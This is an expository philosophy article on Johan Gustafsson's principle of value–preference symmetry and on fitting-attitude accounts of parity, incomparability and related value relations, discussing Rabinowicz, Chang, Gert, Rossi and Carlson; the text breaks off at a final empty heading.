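# Gustafsson on value–preference symmetry and fitting-attitude accounts of value relations

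## Parity, incomparability and the analysis of value as fitting preference

In "Value–Preference Symmetry and Fitting-Attitude Accounts of Value Relations" (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2013), Johan E. Gustafsson examines whether every value relation between two things, such as "better than", has a matching preference relation. He also considers how the answer affects attempts to define value in terms of the preferences people ought to have.

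Two things are on a par when they are comparable in value, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz both work within the fitting-attitude analysis of value, but Gustafsson mainly criticises the analysis of parity that Rabinowicz gave in *Value Relations* (2008). Gustafsson proposes instead that two things are on a par if and only if holding them on a par in preference is required.

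### From single things to comparisons

According to the fitting-attitude analysis, to be valuable is to be something it is fitting, or required, to favour. "Favour" is a placeholder that can be replaced with "desire" to give an account of being desirable, or with "admire" to give an account of being admirable, on which someone is admirable if and only if it is fitting to admire them.

These equivalences sound nearly trivial, but philosophers dispute the order of explanation. Defenders of the analysis typically hold that a person is admirable because admiring them is fitting, and not the other way round. G. E. Moore disagreed, since he took goodness to be a basic property that nothing else explains. Subjectivists disagree too, because they explain value by the responses people have, or would have if they knew more, without appealing to any "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of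 Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, philosophers commonly trace the fitting-attitude view to Henry Sidgwick and Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century and credit T. M. Scanlon with reviving it in 1998. They still argue about whether the normative term in the analysis should be "fitting", "correct", "rational" or "supported by reasons". Rabinowicz mostly writes "rationally required", and little in what follows depends on the choice.

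The analysis must be restricted to reasons that come from the object rather than from the benefits of having the attitude. If someone pays you to admire a scoundrel, you may have an excellent reason to admire him, but he is no more admirable than before. Nobody has found an easy way to distinguish the two kinds of reason precisely.

For comparisons, the relevant kind of favouring is preference. Brentano already held that one good is better than another when it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. In the vocabulary of requirement:

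- x is better than y if and only if a preference for x over y is required;
- x is worse than y if and only if a preference for y over x is required;
- x and y are equally good if and only if indifference between them is required.

Rabinowicz adds some background conditions. The person who has the preference must be familiar with the two items, though not with their value, because that would make the analysis circular. For the same reason, preferring x can't consist in judging that x is better. Every comparison is also made in some respect. Someone who asks whether Mozart is better than Michelangelo may want to know which is the better artist, and then only preferences between them as artists count.

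The last condition helps answer an objection from satisficers, who think it is sometimes permissible not to prefer the better of two things if the worse one is good enough. If they are right, "better" can't mean "required to be preferred". Rabinowicz discusses Michael Slote's example of a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room. The manager knows that the presidential suite is better, but does not prefer to give them the suite. Rabinowicz replies that the example conflates two comparisons. The suite is better as accommodation, but as shelter for a family with nowhere to sleep, the ordinary room may be at least as good, or on a par. The reply works for this case, and Rabinowicz claims only that many of the satisficers' other examples can be answered in a similar way.

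### Two trips and a discount

So far the analysis allows three verdicts: better, worse and equally good. In 2002 Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, drew attention to comparisons where none of these seems right, such as the creativity of Mozart and of Michelangelo, or a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Each is better in some respects and neither is obviously better overall. Henrik Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides Chang's case for parity into three arguments: that some pairs of items stand in none of the three relations, that these items are still comparable, and that vagueness in our comparative words does not explain such cases.

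The first part rests on the small-improvement argument, which several philosophers had put forward before her, Ronald de Sousa as early as 1974. Rabinowicz (2015), in *From Values to Probabilities*, illustrates it with holidays. Suppose that neither a trip to Australia (A) nor a trip to South America (S) is better than the other. A+, the same Australian trip with a $100 discount, is clearly better than A. But $100 is small compared with the difference between the two continents, and it seems wrong to say that A+ is better than S. If A and S were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than S, so they are not equally good.

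The argument is meant to show that two trips need not be about equal in value just because someone is unsure which is better. If A and S were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better trip, but the relation between them stays the same when one is discounted.

One reply is that A and S do stand in one of the three relations, but we don't know which. The other is that the case is vague, so it may be indeterminate which relation holds even though it is determinate that one of them does. On this view, a colour on the border between red and orange is determinately one or the other, but there is no fact about which. A+ could then be determinately better than A without being determinately better than S. Chang argues that neither explanation fits all the cases. Rabinowicz is inclined to believe that there are cases of parity but says that he doesn't know how to prove it.

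Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, it leaves open that A and S are incomparable. Chang's chaining argument is her answer to this. It starts with a plainly bad trip to South America, S0, with a damp room, cancelled flights and a fever in the second week. S0 is worse than A, so it is comparable with A. The trip is then improved a little in one respect at a time, first by drying out the room, until it has become S. Chang's principle is that a small change in one respect can't turn an item that is comparable with A into one that is not. If this principle is right, every trip in the sequence is comparable with A, including S.

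Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, explains that Chang restricts the principle to comparisons that people make by informally balancing one respect against another, because a fixed rule could well produce a sharp break in the sequence. He does not find even the restricted argument especially convincing, because it looks too much like the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough of them leaves a single grain. Similarly, "comparable with A" may be true of S0, false of S, and indeterminate for a stretch in between. Luke Elson (2014) makes this objection at length in *Heaps and Chains*. Chang had anticipated the objection and argued that "is comparable with" is not a vague predicate, but Elson argues that her defence fails.

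The chaining argument is weaker than the small-improvement argument, which requires only a judgement about a single discount and a principle about equal goodness that hardly anyone would deny. The chaining argument requires a principle that holds at every step of a long sequence, and vagueness undermines principles of that kind. Rabinowicz's project can still succeed if both arguments fail, because he aims to show that parity is conceptually possible and to say what it would be.

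### Permission as well as requirement

Rabinowicz builds on an idea from Joshua Gert, who pointed out in 2004 that the normative part of the fitting-attitude analysis can be weak (permission) as well as strong (requirement). An attitude is required if lacking it is not permissible, and permissible if lacking it is not required. Earlier writers in the tradition had used only requirement. Gert observed that we seldom regard our own preferences as the only rational ones. Two people can know the same facts, apply the same precise standards and still rationally choose differently, one booking a trip to Australia and the other a trip to South America.

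Gert's definition of parity was too strict because it required x and y to have the same normative standing in relation to every third item, so that anything better than x would also be better than y. The discount case is a counterexample, since A+ is better than A but not better than S. Rabinowicz drops this requirement. On his definition, two items are on a par if and only if a preference for the first over the second is permissible and so is the opposite preference. The two preferences need not be permissible together.

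The definition fits the kind of case that led people to believe in parity. Suppose a trip to Australia is better for wildlife and a trip to South America is better for ruins. How the trips compare overall depends on the weight given to each respect, and several weightings may be equally defensible. A traveller who cares more about wildlife will prefer Australia all things considered. She can also see that her weighting is optional and judge, without contradicting herself, that the trips are on a par.

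To account for incomparability, Rabinowicz supposes that a person may have a preferential gap between two items, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent person has found the reasons for each item equally strong and is content to take either. A person with a gap sees reasons on each side but has not balanced them, so if she has to choose, she does so with the conflict unresolved. Her choices can sometimes provide indirect evidence of the gap. Someone who prefers A+ to A, but has a gap between each of these and S, might swap A+ for S and later S for A, ending up with her original trip without the discount. This evidence is only indirect because a change of mind between the swaps could produce the same sequence.

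With gaps available, Rabinowicz defines the remaining relations:

- x and y are incomparable if and only if a gap between them is required;
- they are weakly incomparable if and only if a gap is permissible;
- they are fully comparable if and only if a gap is not permissible;
- they are fully on a par if and only if they are on a par and fully comparable.

Rabinowicz uses an analogy to argue that incomparability needs a required gap, not just a permissible one. We don't call a thing undesirable merely because it is permissible not to desire it. Calling it undesirable implies that desiring it would be a mistake. This strict definition makes convincing examples of incomparability scarce. A person and a state of affairs may be incomparable, because it makes no sense to prefer either to the other or to be indifferent. Among things of the same kind, his best candidate is Sophie's choice, in which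 a mother can save only one of her two children and arguably ought to choose without preferring to save either child and without being indifferent. He wonders whether this "ought" is rational or moral.

Parity rules out incomparability, because if you may prefer either of two items, you can't be required to have no settled attitude between them. But items on a par can still be weakly incomparable. If you may prefer A to S, prefer S to A, or have no settled attitude between them, then A and S are on a par but not fully on a par.

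### The intersection model

Gert also proposed a formal model that gives each item a range of permissible strengths of preference. One item is better than another if the weakest permissible preference for the first is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the second. Rabinowicz shows that this model fails when the example also includes S+, the South American trip with $100 off. A+ is better than A, and S+ is better than S, so the range for each discounted trip lies entirely above the range for its full-price version. If the top of the range for A is at least as high as the top for S, the range for A+ also lies above the range for S, which makes A+ better than S. If the top for S is higher, S+ is better than A by the same reasoning. Either way, the model implies a ranking that the example was meant to exclude.

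The ranges treat each item separately, so they cannot capture the requirement that, however strongly you favour Australia, you should favour Australia with a discount more. To capture such requirements, Rabinowicz's intersection model uses a set of items and a non-empty set, K, of all the permissible preference orderings of those items. Within each ordering, preference and indifference must be transitive, but gaps may occur. One item is better than another if every ordering in K places it higher. Two items are equally good if they tie in every ordering, incomparable if every ordering has a gap between them, and on a par if some ordering places the first higher and another places the second higher.

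Suppose that exactly two orderings of the four trips are permissible:

1. A+ > A > S+ > S
2. S+ > S > A+ > A

The first belongs to someone who prefers Australia with or without discounts, and the second to someone with the opposite taste. All six value relations follow from these two.

| Pair | First ordering | Second ordering | Value relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ higher | A+ higher | A+ is better |
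| S+ and S | S+ higher | S+ higher | S+ is better |
| A and S | A higher | S higher | fully on a par |
| A+ and S | A+ higher | S higher | fully on a par |
| A and S+ | A higher | S+ higher | fully on a par |
| A+ and S+ | A+ higher | S+ higher | fully on a par |

Gert's ranges could not reproduce this pattern. It also shows that parity is not transitive, because A+ is on a par with S and S is on a par with A, but A+ is better than A. No two trips are equally good or incomparable, because neither ordering contains a tie or a gap.

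Adding a third permissible ordering shows the difference between parity and full parity. This ordering ranks A+ above A and S+ above S, but has a gap between each Australian trip and each South American one. A+ is still better than A, and S+ is still better than S. The other four pairs are still on a par because the first two orderings are still permissible, but they are now also weakly incomparable and so no longer fully on a par. If the third ordering were the only permissible one, these four pairs would be incomparable.

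The model also explains some of the logic of value. If x is better than y and y is better than z, every permissible ordering places x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z, so betterness is transitive. Similarly, whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other, which is the principle behind the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz concedes that many philosophers regard the transitivity of betterness as a conceptual truth, whereas his model derives it from the plausible but less secure claim that permissible preferences are transitive.

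### Fifteen relations from four positions

A person can take four positions on a pair of items, x and y: prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent, or have a gap. Rabinowicz's approach defines the value relation between the items by which of these positions are permissible. Each position is either permissible or not, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations. The combination in which no position is permissible is impossible, because K contains at least one ordering and every ordering involves one of the four positions on x and y. That leaves 15 basic value relations.

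| Permissible positions | Value relation |
|---|---|
| prefer x | x is better than y |
| prefer y | x is worse than y |
| indifference | equally good |
| gap | incomparable |
| prefer x, prefer y | parity (full) |
| prefer x, prefer y, indifference | parity (full) |
| prefer x, prefer y, gap | parity |
| prefer x, prefer y, indifference, gap | parity |
| prefer x, indifference | no standard name |
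| prefer y, indifference | no standard name |
| prefer x, gap | no standard name |
| prefer y, gap | no standard name |
| indifference, gap | no standard name |
| prefer x, indifference, gap | no standard name |
| prefer y, indifference, gap | no standard name |

Parity covers four rows because its definition requires both opposite preferences to be permissible but leaves open whether indifference is permissible and whether a gap is.

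The seven rows at the bottom show that parity, as Rabinowicz defines it, is narrower than the usual description suggests. For some pairs, one may prefer x or be indifferent, but may not prefer y or have a gap. The items are comparable, neither is better, and they are not equally good, so they are on a par by the usual description. Chang counts such pairs as cases of parity in one of her own models. Rabinowicz thinks this is implausible, since the relation favours x, and would rather say that x is at least as good as y.

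All fifteen relations are logically possible, but some may have no instances. For example, if indifference must be permissible whenever both opposite preferences are, then two of the four kinds of parity have no instances, including the kind in the two-ordering example above. If a gap must also be permissible between any two things that are on a par, only the row with all four positions is left, and parity is a single basic relation like "better than". David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Rabinowicz a counterexample to the first condition: one may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but being indifferent between them seems irrational.

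Even then, parity would differ from the four standard value relations, each of which corresponds to one position that a person is required to take. Parity corresponds to a range of positions, none of them required. Mauro Rossi (2014) points out in *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences* that the framework contains more value relations than preference relations, and Gustafsson rejects this mismatch.

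## The principle of value–preference symmetry and the case for it

Gustafsson's principle of value–preference symmetry is that every value relation has a corresponding preference relation, and every preference relation a corresponding value relation. Rossi gives only the first half in the abstract of *Value and Preference Relations* (2015), but he attributes both halves to Gustafsson in his 2014 paper in French. The two-way version is the better reading because Gustafsson's main argument, if it works at all, supports both directions. According to Rossi, the argument's conclusion is that parity in value exists if and only if parity in preference does. The following account of Gustafsson's reasoning relies on Rossi's two papers.

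A value relation corresponds to a preference relation when the value relation holds if and only if that preference relation is required. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson agree on which preference relation corresponds to each of the four standard value relations.

Rabinowicz departs from the pattern for parity and for other value relations. Only four of the fifteen basic value relations in his scheme have a matching preference relation. He could not give parity a match by adding "preferring one or the other" to the list of attitudes, because a traveller would also be required to have that attitude if the Australian trip were simply better.

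### One normative level and one more attitude

Gustafsson restores the match by adding an attitude, which he calls preferential parity. Two things are on a par if and only if it is required to hold them on a par in preference, and he treats any other non-standard value relation the same way. He claims, as Rossi explains, that we can analyse every value relation without mentioning preferences that are permissible but not required. He does not deny that there are such preferences.

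The choice is therefore between Rabinowicz's analysis, with two normative levels and the usual attitudes, and Gustafsson's, with one level and a longer list of attitudes. Gustafsson thinks his is simpler and more coherent. The gain in simplicity is small, because anyone who has the concept of requirement can use it to define permission, whereas preferential parity is a new attitude that critics say he leaves unexplained. Coherence is a better reason, since it would be odd to pair four value relations with required attitudes but not the rest. But it is a reason only if there are further attitudes to pair with the rest. Gustafsson also claims only that his analysis is better other things being equal, so it has to account for everything Rabinowicz's does, including cases where opposite preferences are both permissible.

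Gustafsson had already worked with additional attitudes in his 2009 licentiate thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*. There he described preferences in terms of swaps, meaning transfers from one state to another. This framework allows for preference relations beyond preferring, dispreferring and indifference, and he used it to give a fitting-attitude analysis of new value relations. His doctoral thesis, *Preference and Choice* (2011), has a section on value–preference symmetry, followed by one on new preference and value relations.

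### The argument from parallel arguments

Gustafsson's main argument for the principle has three premises:

1. The standard value relations correspond to the standard preference relations.
2. To show that the symmetry breaks down elsewhere, one would need a convincing argument for a non-standard value relation that is not, with the necessary changes, a convincing argument for a non-standard preference relation.
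3. Every argument for or against non-standard value relations is just as good an argument for or against non-standard preference relations.

He concludes that value relations and preference relations are symmetric throughout.

In support of the third premise, Gustafsson points out that those who first proposed the main arguments also applied them to preferences. De Sousa formulated the small-improvement argument in terms of preference, and Chang said explicitly that her arguments hold for both value and preference. She regarded this as perhaps the most striking consequence of parity. Rabinowicz quotes her as writing that preferring X, preferring Y and being indifferent "do not span the conceptual space of choice attitudes".

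Gert thought that parity could be explained without adding to the three usual preference relations, and Rabinowicz agrees, except that he also allows for gaps. Gert also described himself as defending the three usual value relations, but Rabinowicz thinks this is a misunderstanding, because parity as Gert explains it holds only when none of those three does. Chang agrees with Gustafsson that there is an additional attitude, but she rejects the idea, which he shares with Gert and Rabinowicz, that comparisons of value are assessments of preference.

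De Sousa and Chang applied their arguments to preferences, which shows that they found the parallel natural, but not that it holds. The inference from the three premises is also weaker than it looks, because the lack of a good argument for an asymmetry would justify believing in symmetry only if symmetry is the sensible default. The evidence for that default is the four standard matches, and one of these was open to dispute from the start, since Rabinowicz had to argue that incomparability needs a required gap and not just a permissible one.

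Another argument for non-standard value relations does not seem to carry over to preferences. Suppose, as Gustafsson accepts can happen, that it is permissible to prefer the Australian trip and also permissible to prefer the South American one. Then no standard preference relation is required, because each excludes the others. So, on the analyses that he and Rabinowicz share, none of the four standard value relations holds. This reasoning involves only familiar attitudes and gives no reason to think there is a further one. Gustafsson could reply that it does not establish a positive relation of parity either, since perhaps no value relation holds between the trips. But Rabinowicz can define such a relation from the two permissions, so the reply succeeds only if there is an independent objection to that definition.

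### Why parity may be basic or derived

Many philosophers doubt that parity is a basic relation. They think that what we call parity may be derived from the standard relations, for instance because it is indeterminate which of them holds. Gustafsson does not have to settle this, because his principle excludes only a mismatch between value relations and attitudes, such as Rabinowicz's combination of parity in value with only the standard attitudes. He thinks that if the arguments for a basic relation of parity succeed, they also establish a basic attitude of preferential parity. If the objections succeed instead, both are derived or neither exists.

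Gustafsson is neutral about parity rather than a tacit believer in it. In one of the papers in *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, he criticises the small-improvement argument on the ground that the reasons for its premises conflict. He argues that there may be a reason to believe each premise but no reason to believe all of them together.

But neutrality constrains how preferential parity can be described, since the description has to fit both possibilities. Rossi notes that if parity in value is basic, the symmetry principle implies that preferential parity cannot be reduced to the standard preference relations.

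### Actual, required and permissible preferences

The third premise depends on whether the arguments for parity remain convincing when they are restated in terms of the preferences a person has, is required to have, or is permitted to have. In the earlier example, A is the trip to Australia, S is the trip to South America, and A+ is the Australian trip at a $100 discount.

| Version | Conclusion of the small-improvement argument | Conclusion of the chaining argument | Consistent with Rabinowicz's analysis? |
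|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | she neither prefers A or S nor is indifferent | she has no gap between them | no |
| Required | neither preference is required, nor is indifference | a gap is not permissible | yes |
| Permissible | neither preference is permissible, nor is indifference | it is permissible not to have a gap | no |

In the case of actual preferences, suppose that a traveller prefers neither A nor S to the other, and that she prefers A+ to A but not to S. She is not indifferent between A and S, because if she were, she would prefer A+ to S. The chaining argument then starts from S0, a bad South American trip that she likes less than A, and reaches S through a series of small improvements. If a small improvement in one respect never creates a gap between two trips that she could compare before, she has no gap between A and S. She must therefore have some attitude to them other than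 preference or indifference.

This would be direct evidence for preferential parity, but the argument has several weaknesses. Rabinowicz uses "gap" to mean the absence of both preference and indifference. By that definition, anyone who has neither has a gap, so the two conclusions contradict each other. To avoid this, Gustafsson needs a narrower sense of "gap", such as having no settled comparative attitude.

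The small-improvement step also requires the traveller's preferences to be transitive, and real people's preferences sometimes aren't. The chaining step is doubtful too, because there is a good explanation of how a gap could appear along the way. The traveller can prefer A to a damp room and a fever without deciding how much wildlife matters compared with ruins. As the South American trip improves, the comparison comes to depend on that decision, which she may never have made.

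Rossi observes that the version for required preferences follows directly from the analysis of the standard value relations that both philosophers accept. The small-improvement argument then shows that neither a preference between A and S nor indifference is required. The chaining argument rules out having a gap.

Gustafsson asks whether we can infer a fourth positive attitude that we are required to have, just as Chang infers a fourth positive value relation. Chang's inference relies on the fact that if two things are comparable and no standard relation holds between them, some other value relation must hold. The parallel inference is invalid for requirements, because a person may be required to have one of several attitudes without being required to have any particular one of them. In symbols, Req(p or q) does not imply that Req(p) or Req(q).

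Rabinowicz's example illustrates this. It has two permissible orderings, one favouring Australia (A) and the other South America (S). No preference between A and S is required, indifference isn't required, and a gap isn't permissible. Both conclusions are therefore true, although every permissible attitude in the example is an ordinary preference.

The same distinction affects how one states the view that the small-improvement argument attacks. According to *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, that view holds that an agent is always rationally required either to prefer one of two alternatives or to be indifferent between them. In the example with two orderings, this requirement holds for every pair of trips. To refute it, one would have to show that it is permissible to have none of these attitudes. Showing that no particular one of them is required would not be enough.

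A further difficulty for the chaining argument is that it depends on the principle that if a gap between A and some trip is not permissible, a small change to that trip in one respect can't make a gap permissible. Rossi suggests that such a change may sometimes make a gap permissible, though not required. Anyone who agrees has to weaken the corresponding principle about value to the claim that if A is fully comparable with one trip, it is at least weakly comparable with a slightly different one, where weak comparability means only that a gap is not required. This is easier to believe, but it can't support a chain, because the first step yields only weak comparability and the next step has to start from full comparability. The difficulty is the same for value and for preference, as Gustafsson's third premise predicts, but it leaves the chaining argument unable to establish parity in either.

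Rabinowicz suggested to Rossi a version of the argument in terms of permissible preferences. In this version, the small-improvement argument has to show that there are two items such that it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. The chaining argument adds that a preferential gap between them is not required. Rabinowicz's analysis rules out such a case, because if preferring either item and being indifferent are all forbidden, a gap is the only position left and must be required. Gustafsson can allow the case by saying that preferential parity is permissible.

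To rule out indifference between A and S, the argument needs a premise that the original example does not support. Suppose that some permissible ordering ranks A and S equally. That ordering must rank A+ above A, and therefore above S, so preferring A+ to S is permissible. This yields a contradiction only if we add that preferring A+ to S is not permissible, which means that a traveller who prefers the discounted Australian trip is making a mistake. In the original example, it seemed wrong to say that A+ is better than S, but by the shared analysis this means only that nobody is required to prefer A+. Rossi also judges this version of the argument considerably more demanding and less plausible than the one about value.

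It is also hard to reconcile with Gustafsson's own views, because he wants to allow that it may be permissible to prefer either of two things that are on a par. He cannot say this about a pair for which the permissible version of the argument succeeds, so at best it would apply only to some cases of parity.

### Indeterminate values and indeterminate preferences

Gustafsson's third premise covers objections as well as arguments, and he has defended one of the main objections himself. In an article in *Utilitas*, also from 2013, he argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. He defends this view against two of Chang's arguments, one based on what it is like to make hard comparisons and the other on the perplexity they cause.

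The objection carries over well to actual preferences. Suppose that a traveller's attitudes do not settle how much she cares about wildlife and ruins. On some ways of making them precise, she prefers the full-price trip A to the South American trip S. On others she prefers S to A, and on every one she prefers the discounted trip A+ to A. It is then determinate that she prefers A+ to A, but indeterminate whether she prefers A+ to S. The premise that she does not prefer A+ to S is not determinately true, so the argument for a further attitude fails just as it does for value. Rossi notes that, on a suggestion Gustafsson makes elsewhere, preferential parity might simply be an indeterminate standard preference.

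The debate over John Broome's collapsing principle also carries over from "better" to "more favoured". Broome argues that in apparent cases of incomparability, it is really indeterminate what is better. He relies on the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is F-er than x, and not false that x is F-er than y, then x is F-er than y. Gustafsson rejects it with an example of two cavaliers who are alike except that one is not bald and the other is a borderline case of baldness. If not being bald makes someone a better cavalier, it is false that the borderline man is better and not false that the man who is not bald is better. Yet it may be indeterminate whether they differ in baldness, so it doesn't follow that the man who is not bald is better. Since Broome's principle is about comparatives in general, it also applies to "more favoured", and someone who cares only whether a cavalier is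 bald provides a counterexample of the same kind.

The parallel is looser for required preferences. If it is indeterminate whether A is better than S, the fitting-attitude analysis implies that it is indeterminate whether preferring A is required. But on Gustafsson's analysis of parity, a particular attitude, such as an indeterminate preference, must be determinately required. One could connect the two by claiming that our preferences ought to be indeterminate wherever the values are, but this is an additional claim. A traveller might definitely prefer A, and it would then be indeterminate whether she had the preference she should.

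### When no value relation holds

Gustafsson also accepts a principle he calls the non-irrationality of axiological constrainedness ("axiological" means "concerning value"). According to Rossi, the principle is that if none of a set of value relations holds between two things, a person is not rationally required to have one of the corresponding preference relations.

The consequences depend on whether we apply this to each relation separately or to the whole set. If we apply it separately, preferring A is not required when A is not better than S, and indifference is not required when they are not equally good. This follows from the shared analysis, and Rabinowicz can accept it without revising his view.

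Rossi applies the principle to the whole set of relations (better, worse and equally good), so that when none of them holds, a person is not required to have one or other of the corresponding preferences. In this form, the principle rules out full parity. When two things are fully on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so the principle implies that a person is not required to prefer one of them or be indifferent. But full parity rules out a gap, in which a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent, so it does require one of these attitudes.

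The same reasoning rules out all eleven of Rabinowicz's non-standard relations, not just full parity. When any of them holds, at least two attitudes are permissible, so no single one is required and none of the matching standard value relations holds. Yet a person is required to have one of the permissible attitudes, because all the others are forbidden. This violates the principle, so only the four relations that already had a matching attitude remain. If we restrict the principle to "better", "worse" and "equally good", it still rules out the four non-standard relations that forbid a gap, including both kinds of full parity, but not the kinds of parity that permit one.

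So if the principle applies to whole sets without restriction, it can't be neutral evidence against Rabinowicz, because within his framework it amounts to denying every value relation that breaks the symmetry. The principle is also not obviously true. A chess player must make some legal move on her turn, although in most positions no particular move is compulsory. Requirements about preference might work the same way, so that a traveller who knows both trips well ought to form a preference between them but may prefer either one. Gustafsson would need to explain why preferences are different.

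The principle also limits what Gustafsson can say about his new attitude, holding two things on a par in preference. Rossi considers the suggestion that this attitude is just preferring one or the other. On Gustafsson's analysis, parity would then require a person to have one of two standard preferences even though neither thing is better, which the principle forbids.

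## What it would be to hold two things on a par in preference

Gustafsson does not say what a preference is, and he thinks his case for symmetry does not require him to. Rossi disagrees. Whether a further attitude is possible depends on what a preference is. If preferences are judgements about value, there is an attitude for every conceivable value relation. If they are dispositions to choose, or differences in how much a person likes two things, it is much less clear what the further attitude could be.

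Gustafsson replies that a fitting-attitude analysis does not have to explain preference relations. This is reasonable up to a point, since we can define the admirable as what it is fitting to admire without first giving a theory of admiration. But we know admiration when we feel it, and nobody has identified preferential parity in a similar way.

Rossi objects that the reply begs the question against Rabinowicz. We could accept an unexplained attitude if we had independent reason to believe in symmetry, but symmetry is what is in dispute. The charge is slightly too strong, because one can show that something exists before knowing what it is like, as astronomers did when they inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. If the small-improvement and chaining arguments, restated for preferences, excluded every familiar attitude, Gustafsson could define preferential parity as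 whatever is left. But the version about required preferences allows that a traveller may have an ordinary preference, and the one about actual preferences depends on a doubtful chaining step, so Gustafsson does need to describe the attitude.

Gustafsson might reply that if we can't make sense of preferential parity, we can't make sense of parity in value either. Rossi answers that this follows only if we already accept value–preference symmetry. Everyone else can explain parity in value as Rabinowicz does: two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer the first to the second and also permissible to prefer the second to the first.

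### Judging that two things are on a par

Gustafsson remarks that symmetry obviously holds if preferences are value judgements, as Daniel Hausman has argued they are. To prefer Australia is then to judge the Australian trip better, to be indifferent is to judge the two trips equally good, and to have a gap is to judge them incomparable. To hold the trips on a par in preference is to judge them on a par in value.

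Rossi points out that this makes the analysis circular. It implies that two things are on a par if and only if one is required to judge that they are on a par, which seems true but doesn't explain what parity is. Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Christine Tappolet, could accept this circularity because they want a fitting-attitude analysis only to show how our concepts are connected, not to reduce value to something else. But symmetry would then be no evidence against Rabinowicz. Each of his fifteen value relations, including the unnamed ones, has a possible judgement to match it, so his framework would be as symmetrical as Gustafsson's.

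The threat of circularity applies to fitting-attitude analyses in general, not only to their treatment of parity. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, calls it an old complaint that the fitting attitude is best seen as an evaluative judgement or experience. He argues that choosing a different attitude does not solve the problem, because on many popular accounts of favouring, some good states of affairs are impossible or irrational to favour. If he is right, this is as much a problem for Rabinowicz as for Gustafsson.

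### Why Rabinowicz also needs preferences that are not judgements

If preferring one trip to another involves judging it better, Gustafsson's analysis is circular, but Rabinowicz's has what is in one respect a more serious problem: it gives the wrong account of parity. His definition would imply that two trips are on a par when it is permissible to judge the first better and also permissible to judge the second better. But if the trips are on a par, both judgements are false.

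Rabinowicz credits Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud with a version of this objection. If preferring Australia means finding the reasons for it stronger, it is hard to see how a traveller who judges the trips to be on a par can prefer Australia without contradicting herself. Rabinowicz again replies that she can regard her way of weighing the reasons as optional. He adds that even if a preference makes Australia appear better to her, she can recognise this as only an appearance, just as we know that a stick in water only looks bent. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because we just see the stick as bent, without being required or permitted to, and the analysis needs preferences that can be required or permitted.

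In *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements*, Rossi (2017) argues that Rabinowicz's three responses to the objection all fail. He proposes defining parity by opposite preferences that are permissible only "relatively", not without qualification. He defends this by distinguishing sufficient from decisive reasons for a preference, which also gives him a longer list of value relations than Rabinowicz's.

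Rossi's repair keeps the idea of opposite preferences, but if neither preference is permissible without qualification when two trips are on a par, it is unclear what attitude a traveller may have. The answer could be indifference or a preferential gap, but Gustafsson could argue that it is a further attitude of the kind he believes in.

### Favouring two things to degrees that are on a par

In 2011 Rabinowicz stopped treating preference as a disposition to choose between two things. On his new account, a traveller has a separate attitude to each trip and favours each to some degree. She prefers Australia if she favours it more, is indifferent if the degrees are the same, and has a gap if the degrees are incommensurable, meaning that they differ but neither is greater. Degrees need not be numbers. He suggests that we may admire both Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, but in such different ways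 that it is hopeless to compare how much we admire each.

Rabinowicz believes the change answers several objections to his earlier account. The transitivity of preference now follows from the transitivity of "greater than" and no longer depends on a norm of rationality. Examples of incomparability are easier to find, because two things may call for different kinds of favouring. A person can favour Mozart more than Haydn even though it makes little sense to talk about choosing Mozart rather than Haydn. The traveller's preference consists of two separate attitudes, so it does not involve a comparison that could conflict with her judgement that the trips are on a par.

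Rossi uses this account to give a noncircular definition of preferential parity, on which to hold two trips on a par is to favour them to degrees that are on a par. This leaves open how degrees can be on a par, which one could explain by adapting Chang's explanation of parity in value. Chang distinguishes zero from nonzero differences in value, and biased differences, which favour one of the items, from unbiased ones. The difference is nonzero and biased when one item is better, and zero and unbiased when the two are equally good. She suggests that parity is a nonzero, unbiased difference, like the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow, which favour neither city.

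Carlson (2007) argues in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that the analogy fails. If one item has five units of value and another three, the unbiased difference is two, but only because the first item has more value. Chang needs an unbiased difference that does not depend on a biased one. The distance between two cities seems to be such a difference, but one city cannot have more distance than another. If we instead compare cities by a property they have to different degrees, such as how northerly they are, the difference again favours one of them. Chang could say that items on a par differ in the quality of their value, not its quantity, but then it is hard to see why they are on a par and not simply incomparable.

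Rossi thinks the same difficulty arises for degrees of favouring. Either one degree is really greater, or preferential parity is a gap. Rabinowicz's example of Newton and Mother Teresa supports him, since the admiration differs in quality and Rabinowicz counts the case as a gap.

Carlson also proposes defining parity by comparison with other items. Call c "almost better" than b if c is not better than b, but either everything better than c is also better than b or everything worse than b is also worse than c. Two items are on a par if neither is better and some third item is better than one and almost better than the other. They are also on a par if a third item is worse than one of them and the other is almost better than it.

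One could apply this definition to degrees of favouring, although Carlson proposes it only for value. Suppose a traveller does not favour the discounted Australian trip A+ more than the South American trip S, but she favours S less than anything she favours more than A+. Since she favours A+ more than the full-price trip A, she favours A and S to degrees that are on a par, and she need not be aware of any mysterious unbiased difference.

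The definition works only if she has attitudes to enough things. Suppose she has considered only the four trips A, A+, S and S+. She prefers each discounted trip to its full-price version but has a gap between each Australian trip and each South American one. She favours no trip more than A+, so it is trivially true that she favours every trip she favours more than A+ more than S as well. By similar reasoning, all four of her gaps count as parity. Carlson's definition of parity in value avoids this because it ranges over all possible bearers of value. A person has attitudes to only some of these, so the transferred definition would have to include attitudes she would have if she thought about more trips. The transferred definition also makes preferential parity a kind of gap, in Rabinowicz's sense, that we identify by her other preferences.

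### Preferring one or the other

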